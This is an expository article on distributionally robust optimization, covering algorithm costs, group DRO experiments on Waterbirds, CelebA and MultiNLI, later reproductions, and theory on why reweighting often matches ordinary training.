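| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ | $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$: 625 | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$: 250 | $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$: 250 |
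| Chi-squared ball, $\rho = 4.5$ | $N/\epsilon^2$: 120 million | $\rho/\epsilon^3$: 4,500 | $\rho/\epsilon^2$: 450 |

The chi-squared ball gained by far the most. One earlier bound for it also didn't grow with $N$, but it grew with the number of parameters, which made it unhelpful for large models. The last column gives a worst-case lower bound for any algorithm that learns about the data only by sampling losses and gradients. The new methods match that bound for CVaR and the penalty. For the ball, there is a gap of a factor of $1/\epsilon$, and Levy and colleagues leave open whether the method can be improved or the lower bound raised.

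### How long it took in practice

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on two image tasks. The smaller was digit recognition, with 60,000 handwritten training images and 600 typed ones. The larger used ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they believed it was the largest DRO problem anyone had solved. In both tasks they trained only a linear classifier, using features from a neural network that had already been trained in the ordinary way. This keeps the loss convex, as the theory requires, and computing each gradient takes much less computation than it would for a full network.

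On ImageNet, full-batch training needed 245 passes through the data to come within 2% of the lowest robust training loss for CVaR, 160 for the chi-squared ball and 180 for the penalty. Training with the best batch sizes needed 9, 5 and 5. Full-batch training therefore took 27 to 36 times as many passes on ImageNet, and it took 9 to 16 times as many on the digits.

Minutes are a different matter, because a computer handles a few large batches more efficiently than many small ones. These are the times for the penalised chi-squared loss on ImageNet, with four processors:

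| Batch size | Passes needed | Minutes per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 120 | 850 |
| 50 | 5 | 23 | 116 |
| 500 | 5 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 150,000 | 26 | 2.1 | 55 |
| Full dataset | 180 | 2.1 | 380 |

Training with batches of ten needed about one twenty-fifth as many passes as full-batch training but took more than twice as long. A batch size of 5,000 worked best, reducing the time 23-fold, from 380 minutes to 16.5.

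The multilevel estimator, which has the best guarantee, did worst. Its gradients were so noisy that it never came within 2% of the optimum in the 30 passes allowed on ImageNet or the 300 allowed on the digits. Plain small batches did much better than their guarantee. At $\alpha = 0.1$ a batch of ten puts all its weight on its worst example, and the general bound on the bias then allows an error as large as the losses themselves. Training with such batches still came within 2% of the optimum on ImageNet in 20 passes. Levy and colleagues measured the bias directly and found it about as large as their theory predicts, but $\bar F_n$ and $F$ had nearly the same minimiser, so the bias did little harm to the model. On the digits, however, the chi-squared ball needed batches larger than 50.

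All these ratios compare DRO with a slower way of doing DRO, so they don't measure how much longer DRO takes than ERM. Still, five to nine passes through ImageNet is not prohibitive, and the experiments show that the dataset no longer has to be small.

### One weight for each group

Group DRO has an easier inner problem, with only four weights to find for Waterbirds where a divergence ball has 4,795. The training loop can simply keep them in memory and adjust them a little at each step. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ for the $m$ groups and repeats these steps:

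1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely whatever its size.
2. Draw a training example from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of $\ell$, by a distance proportional to $q_g$.

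Steps 3 and 4 are exponentiated-gradient ascent, and step 5 is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a weight. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches instead of single examples and add momentum to step 5.

The effect on the weights is easiest to see if we know the loss of every group and update all the weights at once. Take two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 0.1. The multipliers are $e^{0.02} \approx 1.020$ and $e^{0.12} \approx 1.127$, so the second group's new weight is

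$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.127}{0.5 \times 1.020 + 0.5 \times 1.127} \approx 0.525$$

Each step changes the weights only slightly, multiplying their ratio by $e^{0.1}$, a factor that depends only on the difference between the two losses. If the losses stayed fixed, the ratio after 22 steps would be $e^{2.2} \approx 9$, and the second group's weight would be about 0.90. In the sampled version, where each step updates only the group drawn at that step, the same shift takes about 44 steps on average.

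In real training, the losses change. As the second group's weight rises, the model fits that group better and its loss falls. Once the two losses are equal, the ratio of the weights stops changing. If the model then starts to fit the first group worse, that group's loss rises and its weight recovers. A weight can get very small but never reaches zero, so no group drops out permanently.

The gradual update is the main difference from an algorithm that Oren and colleagues published in 2019, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found that algorithm unstable in some settings. This is not surprising, because when two groups have nearly equal losses, a little sampling noise decides which looks worse.

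For the same number of passes through the data, the running time of Sagawa and colleagues' method differed from that of ERM by less than 5%, because computing the losses and gradients takes nearly all the time in both. They used it to train whole neural networks, including ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, and the language model BERT. DRO therefore already had a scalable method for data with group labels when Levy and colleagues wrote that a lack of such methods had held it back.

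There is a guarantee for convex losses. Suppose that the parameters stay within a distance $R$ of zero, that gradients are no longer than $G$, and that losses lie between 0 and $B$. If we average the parameters over all $T$ steps, the worst-group loss of the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible one by an expected amount of at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\left(R^2G^2 + B^2\log m\right)}{T}}$$

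The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate is usual for stochastic gradient descent, but the factor $m$ at the front makes the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grow with the square of the number of groups. With $R = G = B = 1$ and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 150,000 steps for 4 groups and 85 million for 64. These are upper limits, and real problems can need far fewer steps, but this growth is a reason to look for something better.

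### Faster algorithms from 2022

The factor $m$ comes from choosing the groups uniformly. Each group comes up only once in $m$ steps on average, so its loss has to make up for the steps in which it was absent. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, instead choose group $g$ with probability $q_g$. Groups with large weights then come up most often, so the step for the model no longer needs a weight. The algorithm divides the loss by $q_g$ before updating the group weights, which keeps that update correct on average.

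With this change, the number of steps grows like $m \log m$ instead of $m^2 \log m$. For 64 groups and the same assumptions as before, the guarantee falls from 85 million steps to about 107,000. A second version, which updates the weights by a different rule, also removes the logarithm, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of groups. Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

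Soma and colleagues tested their algorithms only on linear models. One test was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with six groups by race and sex. The others used artificial data with 10, 50 or 100 groups. The new algorithms converged faster than that of Sagawa and colleagues, and the difference grew with the number of groups. However, dividing by $q_g$ can produce very large estimates. If a group with a weight of 0.01 is drawn and its example has a loss of 1.2, the estimate for that group is 120. For the experiments, they had to replace one of their algorithms with a more stable variant.

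Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, treat group DRO and every kind of divergence ball with one method. It solves a series of small problems, each confined to a tiny region around the current parameters. The region is so small that no example's loss can change much inside it. Worst-case weights from the centre therefore stay roughly right throughout, and the method can use them to decide which examples to sample. Each region needs a pass or so through the whole dataset to find these weights, but about $1/\epsilon^{2/3}$ regions are enough. The total is of order

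$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^{2/3}} + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

The number of gradient evaluations again depends on the size of the dataset, but hardly at all on the number of groups or the width of the ball. For 1.2 million examples and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method needs about 5.6 million evaluations, compared with 120 million for full batches and 4,500 for small batches with a chi-squared ball of radius 4.5. It is most useful with very wide balls, with very many groups, or at high accuracy. Its bound is lower than $m/\epsilon^2$, the usual rate for group DRO, when there are more than $N\epsilon^{4/3}$ groups. For the same dataset, that threshold is 55,700 groups at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 120 at $\epsilon = 0.001$.

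For smooth losses, Carmon and Hausler add variance reduction, which computes an exact gradient occasionally and in between estimates only how the gradient has changed. For divergence balls this replaces $1/\epsilon^2$ with $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon$. But with 1.2 million examples, $1/\epsilon^2$ is the smaller part of the total until $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.00003, and few people need that precision from a classifier. The method is also not ready to use. The version they analyse includes a search at each stage that takes a lot of computation (other work from the same year removes it), and the user has to set the size of the regions, the amount of smoothing and several step sizes without knowing the right values in advance.

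*Learning Distributionally Robust Models at Scale via Composite Optimization* (2022) treats several variants of DRO as finite-sum composite problems, in which a function acts on an average over the data. A familiar case is DRO with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. It minimises

$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\ell(\theta; z_i)/\lambda}\right)$$

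The logarithm of a batch average is biased for the same reason as a batch CVaR. Methods for composite problems can reduce the bias by carrying an estimate of the inner average from one step to the next, much as group DRO does with its weights. Since 2020, there had been first-order methods for CVaR and chi-squared sets with convex losses that did not slow down in proportion to the size of the dataset, although the paper's abstract says that existing first-order methods do.

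### What is still unsolved or costly

All the guarantees of fast convergence given here assume convex losses, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters. The bounds of Levy and colleagues on the bias of a batch don't need convexity, so $\bar F_n$ stays close to $F$ for a network too, but there is no guarantee that training finds the minimum of either function. People train networks with ERM even though it also lacks this guarantee.

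Group DRO is also used in a way that its theorem doesn't cover. The theorem applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but averaging a network's parameters from very different stages of training can produce a useless network. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep the network from one epoch (one pass through the data) and support this choice with experiments.

Very small groups pose a different problem, because a random batch may contain none of their examples. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a random batch of 128 would contain 1.5 of them on average, and 22% of batches would contain none. Sampling the four groups equally often solves this computational problem. Over 4,795 draws, each of the 56 images then comes up about 21 times, while each image of a landbird on land comes up about once in every three such rounds. However, the group's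 loss is still estimated from the same 56 images.

A group's loss in a single batch is therefore noisy, and the step size $\eta_q$ determines how strongly the weights react to it. If a mislabelled example has a loss of 5, it raises its group's weight relative to the others by 65% at $\eta_q = 0.1$ and by only 5% at $\eta_q = 0.01$. But at 0.01, the shift from 0.5 to 0.90 in the earlier example takes 220 steps instead of 22.

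More groups make all of this harder. Each yes-or-no attribute used to define the groups doubles their number, so five attributes and a two-valued label give 64 groups, and ten attributes give 2,048. Many of those would be tiny or empty in a dataset like CelebA.

Finally, the published running times leave out tuning. To choose a step size, Levy and colleagues ran each method once at each of six values, then at half and double the best two, for a total of ten runs. At their limit of 30 passes, ten runs on ImageNet with batches of 5,000 take more than sixteen hours, compared with the 16.5 minutes that the best setting needs to come within 2%. ERM needs a step size too, but DRO also requires choosing the width of the uncertainty set or the strength of the penalty. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds and CelebA, ERM had three settings to try on each dataset. Group DRO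 had eight, because it also had a correction for small groups with six possible strengths, which they tried at only one level of regularisation to keep the comparison fair. The five extra training runs add far more computation than the 5% added within each run.

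## What happened when it was applied to large neural networks with labelled groups?

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran their group DRO algorithm on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA, using ResNet-50, and on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, using BERT. Both networks had already been trained on other data, and the researchers fine-tuned them, which means they continued the training on the new task. Group DRO needs group labels in training, and Sagawa and colleagues also used them in validation to compare settings by worst-group accuracy.

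At first, with the usual settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. It did much better than ERM on all three datasets only when the networks were prevented from fitting their training data perfectly.

### Training to a perfect fit

The first experiment kept each network's standard regularisation, including an L2 penalty of 0.0001 for ResNet-50. Training was long, with 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO, which, if anything, favoured ERM. All figures in the table are percentages.

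| Dataset | Average test accuracy, ERM | Average test accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group training accuracy, ERM | Worst-group training accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

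Models trained with ERM classified almost every training example correctly, even in the worst group. Their training loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. The errors appeared on new data, mostly in the rare groups. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy fell from training to test by 2.7 points on average and by 40 points in the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore blame the generalisation gap, which group DRO does not directly reduce. A large network can use the background to classify most of the birds and memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, which does little to help it classify new waterbirds on land. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, observed the same pattern on Waterbirds, where ERM fitted every training group perfectly but still failed on waterbirds on land.

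One result in the table doesn't fit this account. Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement in worst-group test accuracy in this setting, but group DRO was 16.9 points ahead on Waterbirds. Each of the two waterbird groups has 642 test images, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), so the gap is more than six standard errors and the choice of test images can't explain it. Sagawa and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. It might come from variation between training runs, since they give a single figure for each setting. The two methods may also have reached zero training loss with different models.

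### Preventing the perfect fit

Next, Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds, ten thousand times the default, and to 0.1 on CelebA, a thousand times the default. In a separate experiment, they used the standard settings but stopped training early, after one pass through each image dataset and three passes through MultiNLI.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Worst-group training accuracy, ERM | Worst-group training accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO | Average test accuracy, ERM | Average test accuracy, group DRO |
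|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

A network trained with a penalty this strong can't fit every training example. Under ERM, the examples it gets wrong are mostly the rare ones, because they have little effect on average accuracy. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. Group DRO prevented this and kept worst-group training accuracy above 90% with the strong penalty. The penalty also shrank the generalisation gap. For group DRO on CelebA, the drop from training to test accuracy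 for blond men, the worst group, fell from 58.9 points to 6.7.

(With early stopping on Waterbirds, group DRO has a higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than on the training set. A likely reason is that the training figure averages over the single pass, when the network was still learning, but the paper doesn't say.)

Which kind of regularisation worked depended on the network. Sagawa and colleagues found that only early stopping improved BERT's worst-group accuracy. They tried seven strengths of L2 penalty, from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty.

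Regularisation does not have to hurt ERM as the strong L2 penalty did. *Elastic Representation* (2025) adds a penalty on the features a network extracts from its input. This raised worst-group accuracy for every method compared, including group DRO, and ERM gained 6.6 points on average. The highest accuracies still came from combining the penalty with group DRO or with PDE, a method that starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

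### An allowance for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the generalisation gap in the Waterbirds model was very uneven. Accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. If two groups have equal training losses but such different gaps, the smaller group will do worse on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss $L_g(\theta)$:

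$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes on the validation set. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap, which typically shrink at that rate as the data grow. The formula is a rule of thumb and may not match the real gaps of a particular network.

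On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. At that value, the formula adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore favours the waterbirds on land until their real training loss is 0.23 lower than that of the landbirds on land. With $C = 4$ the correction was too large, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse. The same terms would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which parameters minimise it.

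The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of that group's errors. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy hardly changed. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so this gain amounts to two more photographs classified correctly. The formula would lead us to expect a small effect, because even the smallest training group has 1,387 images. At $C = 2$, the adjustment would add only 0.05 more to that group's loss than to the largest group's.

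### The tuned comparison

None of those experiments gave ERM its best settings. For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately and kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They also included a third method, upweighting, which samples from every group equally often. Upweighting minimises the unweighted average of the group losses, whereas group DRO minimises the largest group loss.

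| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, upweighting | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Compared with ERM, group DRO gained 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points in worst-group accuracy and lost 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points in average accuracy. On CelebA, it got 74 more of the 180 blond men right and roughly 470 more of the other 19,782 people wrong. By the calculation used for models A and B in the first section, it would make fewer errors than ERM overall only if blond men made up more than about 5.5% of the photographs, but they make up 0.9% of the test set.

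Upweighting came much closer on the two image datasets, where it alone achieved 24.3 of the 27.7 points of improvement on Waterbirds and 35.5 of the 41.1 on CelebA. On CelebA, group DRO classified 160 blond men correctly and upweighting 150, a difference that could easily be chance. On Waterbirds, group DRO's lead is about 22 birds out of 642, or two standard errors. The paper's margins of error reflect only the size of the test groups and leave out variation between training runs.

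Group DRO's advantage over upweighting was clearest on MultiNLI, where it was 12.9 points ahead and upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Upweighting draws the six groups equally often, so each entailment example with a negation word comes up about 23 times as often as in ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it reduces a group's weight once the group's loss is low.

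### How much the design helped

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 10 to 40 percentage points, which agrees with the tuned comparison. The leads in the regularisation experiments are larger, partly because the regularisation made ERM worse. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty was 63.3 points ahead of that weakened model and 24.6 points ahead of ERM with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues later obtained stronger ERM baselines than the tuned one.

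Sagawa and colleagues used only three datasets, and in each they built the groups around a spurious correlation they already knew about. They then measured worst-group accuracy on the same groups. This is a fair test of whether group DRO can remove a known problem, but it provides little evidence about problems nobody has noticed.

One experiment on CelebA, with the strong penalty, used imperfect groups. It replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Combined with hair colour, these make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. This is encouraging, although lipstick is a very good clue to gender. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried a range of groupings on four datasets.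 Some improved on the baseline, while others lowered worst-group accuracy.

The Waterbirds validation set also has an unusually large number of waterbirds on land, with 133, more than twice as many as the training set. If its 1,199 images had the same proportions as the training data, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land, and classifying one of them differently would change the group's accuracy by 7 points.

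Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds may be mistakes in the labels. The dataset labels three species of landbird, including the Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues corrected these labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), and group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%. This is 2.7 points higher than in the original run, but the two runs differ in other ways, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

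### Reruns by other researchers

Many later papers include group DRO's results in their tables, but often these are the original numbers, not independent confirmation. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7 for the three datasets, identical to the 2019 figures, including the margins of error. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it took its Waterbirds and CelebA figures from Sagawa and colleagues.

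*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) provides a more useful check, averaging three new runs of each method. Worst-group accuracy was 83% for group DRO and 60% for ERM on Waterbirds, and 80% and 45% on CelebA. Group DRO therefore kept its large advantage over ERM, but it scored more than 8 points below its original results on both datasets. The paper calls these differences minor and attributes them to how its code samples batches, but they are larger than group DRO's original lead over upweighting on either dataset.

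Two other research teams changed what the rare group looks like at test time. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set wear no glasses and those in the test set all do. Jo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 59.8% for group DRO, and Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, measured 59.2%. These results are about 30 points below the usual figure, but well above the 25.0% that Shen and colleagues report for ERM. Shen and colleagues also changed CivilComments so that toxic comments mentioning Black people also mention white people in the test set but never in training. Group DRO scored 34.8% on this version and ERM 36.8%, with wide margins of error. Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of its training groups, but its uncertainty set does not include changes within a group. Shen and colleagues did not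 test the standard versions of the benchmarks because they consider the leading methods about equally good there by now.

The harshest test is in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). It tests how such methods perform when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine, so it is not a direct replication and doesn't include Waterbirds or MultiNLI. Delzer and Bender trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch with ERM on 800 images, with only 8 in each rare group. They then applied group DRO to the trained network, although people normally use it from the start. All but one of the datasets had two versions, one with a rare group in both classes and the other with a rare group in only one. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent before and after group DRO, using the true group labels.

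| Task | Spurious feature | Rare groups in both classes | Rare group in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square (artificial images) | Background brightness | 1.8 → 50.3 | 12.0 → 58.8 |
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 42.7 |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 38.2 → 39.4 | 40.6 → 43.0 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue (Camelyon17) | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 9.2 → 53.9 | 42.1 → 75.6 |

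On the remaining dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles with at least 93 training images per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 66.7%. Group DRO helped in eight of the nine cases, often by a lot. But the gains were small on hair colour, the one task that Sagawa and colleagues also studied. Group DRO correctly classified only two more of the 165 images in the smallest test group in one version, and four more in the other. Sagawa and colleagues, who had 1,387 training photographs of blond men, gained 41 points over ERM. The shortage of rare examples may explain the difference, but the smaller network, the lack of earlier training and the late application of group DRO could also have contributed.

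Model selection was also unreliable, because Delzer and Bender chose models by the average accuracy across groups, and each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the smiling task, group DRO ended at 4.8% with the true group labels, but at 40.8% with labels that Delzer and Bender estimated by sorting the images according to which parts of them the network relied on. Only a fifth of the images that they had placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. Worse labels are unlikely to have improved the training, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups.

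## Why does it often produce the same model as ordinary training?

When Sagawa and colleagues let their networks fit the training data perfectly, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was the same as ERM's on CelebA and barely higher on MultiNLI. They attributed this to the generalisation gap, but that doesn't explain why the gap is just as wide for group DRO, which gives badly fitted groups extra weight during training. Two separate mathematical arguments give reason to expect DRO and ERM to produce similar models. The interpolation argument applies to every form of DRO that reweights the training data, including group DRO, but only if the model fits every example. An argument by Hu and colleagues also covers models that make mistakes on their training data, but it applies only to divergence-ball DRO in classification.

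### Interpolation in a linear model

If losses can't be negative, a model with zero loss on every training example is a solution to both ERM and DRO, because its average loss is zero and so is its loss under any other weighting, including the worst one. With more parameters than examples, there are usually many such solutions. They can make different predictions on new data, so performance there depends on which solution gradient descent reaches.

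In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) answer this question for a broad family of methods that they call generalised reweighting. At every training step, these methods give each example a weight and update the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The weights may change between steps, so the family includes group DRO and most other versions of DRO. It also includes importance weighting, which uses fixed weights, often chosen so that every group or class counts equally.

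The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts $\theta \cdot x$ for an input $x$, with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta \cdot x - y)^2$. With step size $\eta$, each training step is

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Each example adds a multiple of its own input $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weight $q_i$ changes only the size of that multiple. So if training starts from zero, the parameters are always a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), only one combination fits all the labels.

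Take two examples, $x_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ with label 1 and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ with label −1. The parameters $(1-t,\, -1-t,\, t)$ fit both labels for every $t$, so there are infinitely many solutions, such as $(0, -2, 1)$. But training from zero can only reach points of the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a, b, a+b)$. Fitting the labels then requires $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = -1$, which gives $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and the parameters $(1, -1, 0)$. The table shows the parameters during training with a step size of 0.5.

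| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 (ERM) | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25, 0) | (0.45, −0.05, 0.40) | (0.05, −0.45, −0.40) |
| 10 | (0.94, −0.94, 0) | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) | (0.52, −0.74, −0.22) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

For a new input $(0, 0, 1)$, the three models predict 0, 0.22 and −0.22 after ten steps. After a hundred steps, they all predict 0.

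Training can reach the same model even if the example weights never settle. If we always put the full weight on the example with the higher loss, as the most extreme form of DRO does, the parameters move from $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, -0.75, -0.25)$ to $(0.875, -0.75, 0.125)$ and again approach $(1, -1, 0)$. If we instead drop the second example permanently, training stops at $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, where the model predicts 0.5 for that example although its label is −1. Subsampling, which drops examples, can therefore produce a different model in cases where reweighting can't.

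Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to the same parameters whatever the weights on the training examples. They also prove that the loss goes to zero if each weight converges to a positive number and the learning rate is small enough. To check this, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

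### Wide networks and regularisation

A neural network isn't linear in its parameters, but a very wide one can behave almost as if it were. When each layer has a huge number of units, training can fit the data while moving every parameter only slightly. The network's output then stays close to a linear approximation around the starting point:

$$f(x; \theta) \;\approx\; f(x; \theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$$

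This is a linear model with the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ as its inputs, so the earlier argument applies. For the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that a wide network trained with reweighting ends up making nearly the same predictions as one trained with ERM from the same starting point. The bound on the difference shrinks as the width to the power −1/4, so halving the bound requires a network sixteen times as wide.

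The theorem needs the same conditions on the weights and learning rate as before, and it covers only fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained without early stopping. ResNet-50 and BERT, which Sagawa and colleagues used, are not fully connected networks. More importantly, the features of a network in the near-linear regime hardly change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this regime might not carry over to other networks. *Contextures* (2025) restates their conclusion that generalised reweighting can't improve on ERM, but under similar assumptions, so it doesn't extend the result to ordinary networks.

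An L2 penalty can give the example weights a lasting effect, but only if it is strong enough to stop the model fitting the data. In the two-example problem, suppose we add $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and compare equal weights with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Predictions for $x_1$ and $x_2$, equal weights | Predictions for $x_1$ and $x_2$, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
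| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 and −0.98 | 0.99 and −0.91 |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.60 and 0.13 |

The weights make little difference with the weak penalty, but with the strong one the model can't fit either label well, and the weights determine which example it fits better. Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that if a wide network's training loss ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their experiment with six digits, a penalty of 0.1 still led to the same parameters for all three methods, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led to different ones. Sagawa and colleagues had also needed a very strong penalty on Waterbirds and CelebA.

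### Classification losses

Classifiers are normally trained with the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. With labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y\,(\theta \cdot x)$ is positive for a correct answer. This loss never reaches zero, so if a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent keeps making the parameters larger. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the parameters.

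When the margin is large, the loss of an example with weight $w$ is about

$$w\, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. This is a big change when margins are around 3, but hardly noticeable when they are around 300.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the parameters of a linear model converge to the same direction for all fixed positive weights. That direction is the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given length. In the two-example problem, it is again $(1, -1, 0)$, scaled to length one. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this intuitively by noting that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including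 it three times, and copies of a point don't change which boundary has the largest margin.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training but converge to positive numbers, as group DRO's weights did in their experiments. However, they have no such theorem for unregularised networks with the logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. Their theorem for networks with an L2 penalty is weak. For a training loss of $\epsilon$, it guarantees agreement with the maximum-margin classifier only on inputs where that classifier's output exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to $10^{-8}$ only about halves this threshold. The theory therefore leaves more room for weights to affect the trained model in classification.

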